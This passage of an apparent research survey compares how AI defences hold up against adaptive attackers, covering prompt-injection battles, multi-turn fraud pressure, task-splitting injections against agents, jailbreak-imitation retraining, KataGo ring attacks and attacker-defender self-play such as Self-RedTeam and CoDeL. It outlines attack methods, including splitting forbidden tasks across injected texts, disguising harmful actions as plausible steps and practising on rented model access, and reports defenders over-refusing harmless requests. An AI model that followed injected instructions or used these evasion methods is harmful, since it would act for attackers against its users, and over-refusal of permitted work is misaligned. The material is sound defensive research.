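The replay experiment is consistent with this, with one exception. Input sequences that had beaten Gemini worked in only 6 of 114 trials against GPT-5.4. The exception is that sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, about as often as on GPT-5.4 itself. An attack developed on a harder target may carry over to an easier one. A third of replays against the original target failed, so luck played some part in the original wins.

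Nearly all the protection defenders gained from remembering the dialogue came from one scenario, in which the defender had to list tasks from meeting notes. Attackers' wins there fell from 13 to 1 out of 18. They fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the reviewing scenario. These results are not enough to conclude that memory protects defenders in general.

The attacker's instructions mattered even more. Against a defender without memory, an attacker with instructions suited to separate sessions won 31 of 54 battles, while one with instructions for a continuous dialogue won 2. A tester who gave the attacker unsuitable instructions could easily have concluded that this defender was strong.

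The overall rate also depends on what counts as a win. In a customer-support scenario, the attacker won if a certain referral code appeared in any drafted reply, even a reply to the attacker's own message. This fairly mild failure accounts for 30 of the 108 wins, and without that scenario the overall rate would be 8.7% instead of 11.4%. A broader rule, which searched the whole output for forbidden text, raised the count to 152 wins, or 16.1%. Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the three defenders in an earlier conference abstract, and 7.9% to 16.8% in the later version. The large gap between the first attempt and the fifteenth remains under all of these choices.

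### Pressure within one conversation

In those battles, a refusal used up only one of the attacker's attempts. In a single conversation, the defender can see the earlier messages, and a refusal may end the exchange. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of pressure on models that had to spot fraud. In the single-turn test, the model saw only the fraudster's final message. In the replay test, it received a recorded series of up to four messages that grew more insistent. In the adaptive test, a program rewrote each later message depending on whether the model had just rejected the approach, asked a question or complied.

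Each test used 80 fraud cases, spread over two models. In the single-turn test, the models rejected 77.5% of them. For the longer tests, the researchers measured the share of cases the models had rejected by the end of each of the four messages, then averaged the four figures, so earlier refusals counted for more. The average was 84.7% under replay and 83.8% under adaptive pressure. The difference equals three refusals each coming one message later. The models gave in to 6 of the 80 fraudsters in each of the longer tests.

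Adaptation added almost nothing here, largely because of the design. The adaptive attacker always opened with the recorded first message, and the models rejected 62 of the 80 cases at that point, leaving at most 18 conversations in which the attacker could adapt. In those, it learned only which of three labels the model had chosen, and it worked mainly from templates. Jain and colleagues' attackers read the full replies and could start again after a refusal, so the two results do not conflict.

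The longer tests also made the defenders look safer than the single-turn test did, because a model that missed the fraud at first had further chances to catch it. But those extra chances led the models to wrongly reject more harmless conversations too, with the share rising from 21% after the first message to 36% by the end. Adding structured data about the accounts and organisations involved raised the average for fraud under adaptive pressure to as much as 96%. But the same kind of data led the models to reject more than 80% of harmless conversations, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that a defender is usable.

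Extra turns helped the attacker far more in a benchmark where each turn could complete part of the attack. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents on 644 malicious tasks. One language model planned each attack, a second carried it out and revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, and a third judged whether it had succeeded. One type of attack, task injection, splits a forbidden task into smaller actions and spreads the instructions for them over several pieces of text that the agent reads. The share of tasks on which it succeeded against GPT-4o rose from zero with no attack turns to about 80% with five. Against the open model Qwen-3, the share reached about 90% within three turns and then levelled off.

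These curves reflect more than learning. At zero turns there is no attack, and with only one or two turns a multi-part plan may fail simply because the attacker cannot deliver all of it. Letting the attacker revise its text more times also raised success, but more gradually than adding turns did. Splitting up the task therefore seems to have mattered more than refining the wording, although this comparison covered only two target models and two types of attack.

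The longer attack's gain over a conventional attack with a single fixed injection varied widely between agents. The success rate rose from 2% to 22% against GPT-5.1, from 63% to 80% against GPT-4o, and only from 41% to 43% against Gemini 3 Flash. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted both attacks every time, but a malicious user who led it through a chain of actions that each looked harmless succeeded in 73% of cases.

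### Attackers with limited attempts

Providers limit the rate of requests, ban accounts and watch for repeated failures, so results obtained with a large budget may overstate the risk. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power, a tradition the team traces to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They accept defences that would take an impossible amount of computation to break, as good encryption does, but not defences that fail after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

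This is a good answer to a developer who claims that a defence is robust. It is less helpful to a provider who wants to predict how many attacks will succeed next month, because that depends on how much effort each success takes. In Jain and colleagues' battles, attackers made 13,189 attempts for 108 wins, or about 122 attempts per win. If the provider had shut each attacker out after three attempts, the same transcripts would contain 35 wins, and the share of battles lost would fall from 11.4% to 3.7%. Time would not have limited the attackers, since the average battle took less than seven minutes.

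A defence can also slow attackers down without stopping them. In one scenario of the human contest, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. People still broke every challenge in the contest, so counting battles won would miss the extra work that MELON caused for attackers on Gemini, which would matter a great deal to an attacker who loses an account after ten failures.

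The budget objection is weaker for many of the other results, because the attackers used little of their budget. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and against Gemini it often succeeded within 20. A query limit would have to be strict to stop these attacks.

Feedback may be the less realistic part of these tests. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and the search attack on filters received each filter's confidence score. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never find out what the agent did with it. In the control experiment, the attackers without a history won nothing despite having 15 attempts per battle. This suggests that hiding results from attackers can help protect a system, in addition to limiting their attempts. But a real attacker would at least remember what they had already tried, so the control probably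 exaggerates the effect.

An attacker can get around limits on attempts and feedback by practising elsewhere. If the target is a public model, the attacker can rent access to it, develop the attack under another name and send the victim only the finished version. The replays suggest that this would often work if the attacker practises on the same model the victim uses, and rarely otherwise. Each replay included the failed inputs that led up to the original win, so a victim might receive several suspicious messages before the one that worked. The limits therefore protect best when attackers cannot get their own access to the same model with the same defences.

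## How much does a defender gain from learning from past attacks?

A provider can collect the attacks that reach its system and use them to improve the defence, even if it cannot stop attackers from practising elsewhere. The updated defence usually stops those attacks but, as with the defence RPO, may do little against an attacker that adapts to it.

### Questions written to fool a model

Some early experiments with repeated updates studied natural language inference rather than security. In this task, a model decides whether a short text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of a contest between people and models. Paid workers received a text and a target answer, and wrote statements until the model answered wrongly or they ran out of tries. Other workers checked that the target answer was correct.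 The researchers then trained a new model on the collected statements and started the next round.

Later models were harder to fool. The share of statements that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, while the third added other kinds of text. On the third round's Wikipedia passages alone, the share was 6.9%. However, the researchers also switched from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger language model, after the first round, so training on past attacks may explain only part of the first drop.

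Nie and colleagues set aside at least 1,000 statements from each round as a test, all of which had fooled the model. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the three tests as the researchers added training data. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary data and round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
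| Ordinary data and rounds 1–2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary data and rounds 1–3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

This version of BERT scores zero on the first test by design, because that test contains only statements it got wrong. The other two tests contain statements that RoBERTa got wrong, so they measure more fairly how far BERT's training carried over. Data from the first round raised BERT's accuracy by 44 percentage points on that round's test, by less than 4 on the second and by half a point on the third. Two rounds of data only raised its accuracy on the third test to the level of guessing. On every test, the largest gain came when data from the same round was added to the training. The later rounds also supplied more data, which explains part of this pattern.

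Training on all three rounds helped on one independent test. RoBERTa's accuracy on questions about numbers rose from 62% to 81%. About a third of the statements that fooled the models in the first two rounds involved numbers or dates. RoBERTa's accuracy on questions about opposites rose by 4 to 5 points, while its accuracy on tests of negation, word overlap, length and spelling errors changed by less than one point.

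Three rounds may be too few. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They used only ten paragraphs of text so that the model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote statements without seeing a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. The researchers then trained the same starting model on each group's data and tested it on nearly 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs, written by experts who didn't see a model.

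The ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the data from the group facing the updated model gave the highest, at 84.4%. It led to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary data gave an accuracy of about 79%. The data from the group facing the fixed model came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

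When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, the gaps between the three kinds of data were smaller. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed model and 85.8% with data from the updated one. Most of the gain therefore came from having any extra data about these paragraphs. Updating the opponent every round added 1.2 percentage points more than using a fixed one. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one.

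The expert test measured understanding of the ten paragraphs, and its statements were not attacks on the final model. Twenty rounds improved coverage of this very small domain, but on two standard tests with other texts, all three trained models did about as well as the starting model.

### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Defenders can learn more from each observed jailbreak by generating imitations of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some jailbreaks will always get through and study how well a provider can block them afterwards. In their best method, once the provider spots a successful jailbreak, a language model summarises its strategy and writes imitations aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The provider then retrains its input guard, a smaller model that screens requests, on these imitations and an equal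 number of harmless requests.

The researchers tested this on three chat models with six jailbreak strategies, giving the guard one successful example of each strategy. Afterwards, the share of attacks that succeeded was 99.6% lower for the same strategies on new harmful requests and 93.6% lower for unseen variants of the strategies. These are relative reductions, so of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before the update, about 4 still would in the first case and 64 in the second.

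Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the guard on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks across both tests succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they added the imitations. The type of update mattered too. A filter made of text-matching rules also cut the success of known strategies more than fifteenfold after one example of each, but it lost far more of its effect on the variants than the retrained guard did.

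The result for variants is the best evidence here that a fix can stop attacks other than those it was based on, but the evidence covers only close variations on them. A typical variant kept the strategy and disguised the request differently. Peng and colleagues designed the variants themselves, and the guard had seen some form of every strategy in the test, so the 93.6% figure does not apply to an attacker who uses a new strategy. They acknowledge that attackers who learn how the method works may be able to design strategies around it.

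Retraining only slightly increased the number of harmless requests the guard refused. But the guard's harmless training examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so a provider might see more wrong refusals in practice. The method also requires someone to notice the first successful jailbreak, and it is little help if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

### Go programs retrained against their attackers

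Go should favour the defender, because the best programs play far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and nobody can dispute who won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the attacker could query that copy's network to predict its replies.

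The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result is still open, and the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo produced a second attacker that used a different method. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This worked even when KataGo examined thousands of positions before each move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

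In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the second attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues resumed the attacker's training against the new versions, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. The extra training took about half as much computing time as the attacker had originally needed. But the attacker won less often for the same amount of computing than it had in the original attack, so they thought that much more retraining of KataGo might eventually make attacks require too much computing to be practical.

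In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) first beat a December 2023 version of KataGo with another ring attack and with an unrelated trick. In the trick, KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeated positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developers added examples of both attacks to its training, but the researchers still beat the May 2024 version with a larger ring.

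The researchers then ran their own nine rounds of retraining, and played 18% of the defender's training games against the latest attacker. In each round, they trained the defender until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the attacker against that defender. With a modest amount of search, each new defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. A ninth attacker, trained against the final defender, still won often.

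In the table, the last column gives the number of positions KataGo examined per move in its games against the new attacker.

| Update to KataGo | Earlier attacker's wins | New attacker's wins | Positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | 0 of 50 games | 47% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | – | 65% | 4,096 |
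| Training on further attacks, May 2024 version | – | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining | a few per cent | 42% | 65,536 |

The new attackers' win rates do not form a trend, because the attackers had different training budgets and KataGo searched more in some tests than in others. Still, the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the final defender, starting from an early version of Wang and colleagues' ring attacker. This attacker won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The original ring attacker had won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

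In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attacker did fairly poorly against the defender of the same round. A tester who stopped at one of those rounds could have overestimated how much retraining protected the defender. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of these defenders too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers did poorly because they had become stuck during training.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as retraining the defenders against them. But the ninth attacker used only 26% of the computing that had gone into the final defender, including KataGo's original training. Someone with far fewer resources than the original developers could therefore carry out the attack.

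People can defend against one ring about as easily as another, but KataGo had to learn the variations almost one at a time. The type of neural network does not seem to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a different type from KataGo's, and a retrained ring attacker won 78% of its games against that program.

### Why old attacks can fail while new ones still work

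A simple model shows how a defender can stop every recorded attack and remain easy to break. Suppose an attacker tries inputs at random and 1% of them succeed, so that a first success takes 100 tries on average. After each update round, the defender closes the weakness that the attacker found, together with a share *g* of all the remaining ones. After *n* rounds, the share of inputs that still succeed is roughly

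1% × (1 − *g*)^*n*

If *g* is 5%, nine rounds reduce this share to 0.63%. An attacker starting a new search then needs about 159 tries on average to succeed, and one with 1,000 tries is almost certain to succeed. If *g* is 50%, the share falls to about 0.002%. The attacker then needs about 51,000 tries on average, and has a 2% chance of succeeding within 1,000. Replaying the recorded attacks would give a success rate of zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a defence that is nearly as weak as before from one that is 500 times harder to break.

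Real attackers search better than this, and *g* varies between weaknesses. The update in *Rapid Response* covered most variants of a known strategy, which corresponds to a high *g* among close relatives. In Go, each fix covered the earlier attacks, but enough other rings still worked that a new attacker could find one.

It can be hard to predict which similarities between past and new attacks will help a defender. *PoolFlip* (2025) describes a simulated contest in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computing resource. The researchers trained a defender against varied attackers with a timing setting of 4. It did well against unseen attackers with a setting of 8, a multiple of 4, but less well against some with a setting of 6, even though 6 is closer to 4.

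A retest after an update should also not rely on the attacker that did best last time. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment that ran one attack method with 432 different settings against each of six defences for reinforcement-learning agents. The most damaging 5% of settings overlapped little between defences, so a tester who tuned the attack on one defence and reused it on another would often have overestimated the second defence's robustness.

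### When attacks change slowly

Repeated updates work much better when new attacks resemble recent ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

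The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own labels of new requests as harmful or harmless. After the first month, no human checked these labels. At a setting where the detector wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, and human labels for every request would have done no better.

This is an exception to the pattern in Go, because the detector kept up with jailbreaks that had not existed when its training began. Piet and colleagues attribute its success to the slow change in the jailbreaks that people share and reuse. If each week's attacks differ only a little from last week's, the detector recognises most of them and can learn from the wording it hasn't seen before. The defender also adapts faster than the attackers here, which Zrnic and colleagues found to be an advantage in a zero-sum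 game.

However, the study assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. It also covers only attacks written by hand that fit in a single message and work for many harmful requests. An attacker who searches against the current detector could suddenly change the attack, and a detector that learns from its own labels would then record the new attack as harmless.

Piet and colleagues built a second system to catch such cases. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, attaches the jailbreak to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. When both systems wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, the second system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But the second system caught some machine-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed. Because it raises more false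 alarms, the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts to possible new attacks instead of to retrain the detector automatically.

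## What happens when attacker and defender are trained against each other?

In the Go experiments, each side stayed fixed while the other trained, and a new attacker could still beat the defender after nine rounds. In co-training, the two sides learn simultaneously or in short turns, so neither trains for long against an outdated opponent, and training can expose new weaknesses in the defender before its release.

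*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind called Self-RedTeam. It uses self-play, meaning that one language model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. The researchers applied it to five fairly small models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, including a Llama model whose safety training had been removed.

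### One training step in Self-RedTeam

A step starts with seed prompts, which are plain requests from a collection of 26,000. Half ask for something harmful. The other half resemble harmful requests but are innocent, such as asking for a program that reads public government files rather than deletes them.

The same model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it reasons privately and then rewrites a seed prompt. It should disguise a harmful seed while keeping its aim, and make a benign seed look suspicious while keeping it innocent. The model then gets the defender's instructions and the rewritten prompt, but not the attacker's reasoning. It again reasons privately before writing a response.

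A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses it for doing the reverse. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. If each amount is one point, the totals are as follows.

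| Prompt, according to the judge | Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

If all the prompts were harmful, a defender could earn the highest score by refusing everything. With an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, refusing everything earns an average of one point per prompt, while a defender that tells them apart earns two. Half of the seeds also go to the defender without rewriting, so it keeps practising on plain requests.

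Two further rewards don't depend on who wins. The attacker and defender each receive one for keeping private reasoning separate from public text. The attacker receives the other if the judge gives its rewritten prompt the same label as the seed prompt, which discourages it from shifting the balance between harmful and benign prompts.

The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that text that earned high rewards becomes more likely in both roles. It compares each reward only with others for the same role, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. The updated model plays both sides in the next step, and training stops after 200 steps. Because both roles change together, neither can reach a best response before the other changes, so neither is clearly the leader in Zrnic and colleagues' sense.

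### The theorem and its assumptions

Liu and colleagues prove that, in their simplified game, a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one. A refusal counts as safe but unhelpful and scores 0.

At equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe response to any prompt. Suppose it did. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score to −1, the lowest possible. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, or the attacker would switch, so the defender's average must already be −1. But the defender could raise its average to 0 by refusing everything, so this pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

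The theorem describes an end point but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee that training will reach it. The two sides may cycle without converging, or the attacker may stop improving while weaknesses remain. A high score against the current attacker doesn't show that training has reached equilibrium, which requires that no possible attacker could do better. Late in training, nearly all of the defender's responses to the attacker it trained with were harmless, yet other attackers could still break the finished models.

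A "safe" response in the theorem is one that the judge labels safe. If the judge misses some kind of harm, training doesn't reward the attacker for causing it or the defender for avoiding it. Liu and colleagues retrained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the version trained with WildGuard. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from fitting WildGuard's quirks, although the two judges may share some errors.

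The actual rewards also differ from those in the proof because refusing a harmful prompt earns a bonus instead of zero. If the two amounts are equal, as in the table, a harmful answer to a prompt judged benign scores the same as a refusal, so the rewards don't favor refusing. The attacker's reward for keeping the seed's label discourages such prompts in training, but an outside attacker would benefit from finding one.

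Liu and colleagues try to reconcile the proof with practice by treating the extra rewards as limits on the strategies each side may use. One limit forbids the defender from refusing benign prompts. They hold that the theorem then applies unchanged, but its proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this limit rules out. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers all others safely.

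Finally, the proof assumes that a model always gives the same response to a given prompt, but a language model's responses usually vary. For such a model, the proof shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. If safe responses to a prompt score 0.25, the average is still 0 when one response in five is unsafe. Correcting this would benefit the defender only on prompts that the attacker sends. An outside attacker who found one of the other prompts could resend it until the model gave an unsafe response.

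### Self-play compared with training on fixed prompts

To see what an opponent that adapts adds, Liu and colleagues trained other copies of the same models only as defenders, on a fixed set of prompts. The table compares this method with self-play on four static tests. Each cell gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, first after defender-only training and then after self-play. All of these versions also trained on ordinary conversation.

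| Model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 65.5%, 53.9% | 30.0%, 24.5% | 19.3%, 17.8% | 32.8%, 33.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6%, 48.9% | 20.2%, 17.9% | 15.9%, 16.1% | 21.4%, 22.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.5%, 37.2% | 12.2%, 8.0% | 8.4%, 6.4% | 10.4%, 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9%, 21.4% | 10.2%, 9.4% | 13.7%, 14.4% | 23.0%, 23.9% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest for all four models. The largest gains were on WildJailbreak, whose disguised prompts come from the same collection as the training seeds. Results were mixed on HarmBench, which contains recorded attacks on many other models. Self-play brought no gain for any model on DAN, a set of prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules.

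The comparison also gave self-play an advantage unrelated to adaptation. Its attacker's rewritten prompts added 50% more training samples. Liu and colleagues call the fixed prompts static attacks, but the collection they drew on contained only plain requests, so the defender-only models may never have trained on disguised requests. A fairer control would train the defender on a fixed set of disguised attacks.

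### Freezing one side at a time

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of this kind. CoDeL trains an agent to resist indirect prompt injection. The attacking language model doesn't change, but it directs a search that learns from earlier results. The search chooses when the agent will meet the injected text, which attack method to use and how to word the text. It tries 15 attacks per task in each round and returns more often to choices that have worked. It also favours attacks after which the agent carries on normally for several steps before following the attacker's instructions, because these are harder to notice.

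The defender then trains on the tasks containing the new attacks and on some clean tasks. It gains 2 points for recognising and refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying one out. It also gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step, so it can't get a good score by giving up.

Yang and colleagues ran this loop with both sides adapting and then with one side frozen. The rates below are shares of attempts during training on the AgentDojo benchmark.

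| Who adapts | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% after ten rounds |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The attack success rate fell fastest with a frozen attacker, but the rows are based on different attacks. The frozen attacker used AgentDojo's original set throughout, so a rate of 0% means only that the defender had learned to resist that set. When both sides adapted, the 3.2% rate was for attacks that the search had just fitted to the current defender. Yang and colleagues also tested both defenders on held-out AgentDojo tasks after training. Attacks succeeded in 9.7% of cases against the defender trained against the frozen attacker, despite its 0% rate in training, and in 4.2% against the co-trained defender.

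Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goal, the position of the attack text and the tool to be misused. Each rewrite presented the harmful action as a plausible part of the agent's work and put several reasonable steps before it. The number of successful attacks rose against all three existing defences they tested, from 3 to 10 of 48 against Meta-SecAlign, from 7 to 16 against the filter PIGuard, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, which checks each action the agent proposes.

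These defences had partly learned to recognise typical signs of an injection, such as an abrupt order unrelated to the task. Training on a fixed set of attacks rewards a defender for recognising such signs, and once none of those attacks succeed, the defender has little more to learn from them. Yang and colleagues did not try the 48 rewrites on their own frozen-attacker version, so the evidence that this version had the same fault is indirect.

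Most of CoDeL's improvement came from training on fixed attacks. Attacks succeeded against the original model in 36.4% of cases. Training on fixed attacks lowered that rate by 26.7 percentage points, and adapting the attacks lowered it by another 5.5. The second reduction was smaller, but it more than halved the remaining success rate.

The order of training can also affect the attack success rate that researchers report. Yang and colleagues describe MAGIC, a 2026 method by Wen and colleagues, as training the attacker and the defender in alternation. Attack success will tend to be lower if measured just after the defender's turn than just after the attacker's. AdvGame, introduced by Paulus and colleagues in 2025, treats safety training as a non-cooperative game, in which each player pursues its own aim. Liu and colleagues class it with their own method as online training, where the models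 learn from attacks and responses as they produce them.

### Do the attacks stay varied?

A defender trained against an attacker can learn only about the attacks that attacker produces. If the attacker finds one trick and repeats it, the defender may become very good at stopping that trick and little else.

Liu and colleagues report that self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other, produced more varied attacks than attacker-only training, in which the defender never changes. The attacker-only model drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever seed it received, and used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning.

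Two later studies found that attacks can narrow even when both sides train. In the first, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a Qwen attacker against a separate, smaller defender. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals, and another model converted them into lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are similar. Let *d*(*b*, *u*) be the average distance between pairs of attacks for goal *b* after *u* attacker updates. The share of the original diversity that remains is

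sum over *b* of *d*(*b*, *u*) ÷ sum over *b* of *d*(*b*, 0)

In three co-trained runs, the attacks became far more successful but less varied. On a measure where 1 means as varied as before training, the runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), added a run with a frozen defender and a co-trained run in which the attacker learned at half speed.

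| Run | Diversity left after 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained, attacker at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 |

Training against a changing defender delayed the attacker's loss of diversity by about six updates but did not prevent it. The results after 12 updates seem to confirm the claim for self-play, but by update 24 the co-trained attacker had lost almost as much diversity as the one facing a frozen defender.

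There was only one run of each kind, and chance differences were large early on. The first two runs in the table differed by 0.16 after two updates, when neither defender had changed. The three co-trained runs from the first study were at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates, so 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen-defender run was still below all four.

Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to the attacker's reward, which depended only on whether an attack succeeded. Some attack patterns worked better than others from the start, and each update probably made the better ones more common. An attack succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. This advantage was about the same whether or not the defender had been updated between rounds. By the end, more than 80% of the co-trained attacker's prompts began with the same four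 words. But Tava did not test a different reward, so the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

Tava and Liu and colleagues disagree partly because they measured different things. Liu and colleagues compared attacks written from 1,000 different seeds, while Tava's main measure compares attacks on the same goal. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the distance between attacks on different goals also fell in Tava's experiment, from 0.232 to 0.136 with co-training and to 0.124 with a frozen defender.

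The strength of the defender's training may matter more. Self-RedTeam updates the defender at every step, and its attacker succeeded less often as training went on. Tava's defender received about 12 small adjustments after every second attacker update, and 57% to 65% of the co-trained attacker's attempts still succeeded near the end. Training puts little pressure on an attacker to change an attack that works this often. A more responsive defender might have pushed it toward other attacks, though neither study tests this directly.

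Self-play alone was not enough to keep attacks diverse in Self-RedTeam either. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning but kept the self-play, the attacks were less diverse than in any other version they compared.

### Attackers the defender did not train with

Once a provider deploys the finished model, the next attacker again has the last move. Liu and colleagues tested their models against three such attackers. PAIR rewrites a prompt after seeing each response, AutoDAN builds new prompts from the most successful earlier ones, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several messages. The table gives the share of goals reached before and after Self-RedTeam training, counting each goal as one battle.

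| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 29.7%, 14.8% | 51.8%, 45.2% | 88%, 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.5%, 18.5% | 55.5%, 33.6% | 88%, 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21.8%, 10.8% | 17.0%, 10.5% | 76%, 66% |

Some protection carried over to all three attackers. It was weakest against X-Teaming, which still reached most of its goals. X-Teaming spreads a request over three messages, while Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges. The X-Teaming test used 50 goals, so the change for the 7B model is four goals and could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues did not run these attackers against the defender-only models, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from co-training.

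Yang and colleagues tested CoDeL against two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence, AutoDojo and ASPI. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 8.1% of cases and ASPI's in 12.4%, compared with 4.2% on the standard test. Against Meta-SecAlign, the best of the other three defences in this comparison, they succeeded in 18.9% and 17.5% of cases. Both sets use AgentDojo's tasks, on which CoDeL had trained, so only the attacks were new.

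These figures depend on the strength of the outside attacker. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against their version of Meta-SecAlign on selected AgentDojo tasks, about five times AutoDojo's rate here. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues retrained Meta-SecAlign for their tests and Nasr and colleagues counted battles. Still, a stronger search might also succeed against CoDeL far more than 8.1% of the time.

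A third test set, LatentDojo, contains 132 attacks that CoDeL's own search found against a frozen defender. CoDeL resisted them better than the other defences did, but it had trained against the same kind of search, so the test is closer to its training than to an independent evaluation.

### The cost in usefulness

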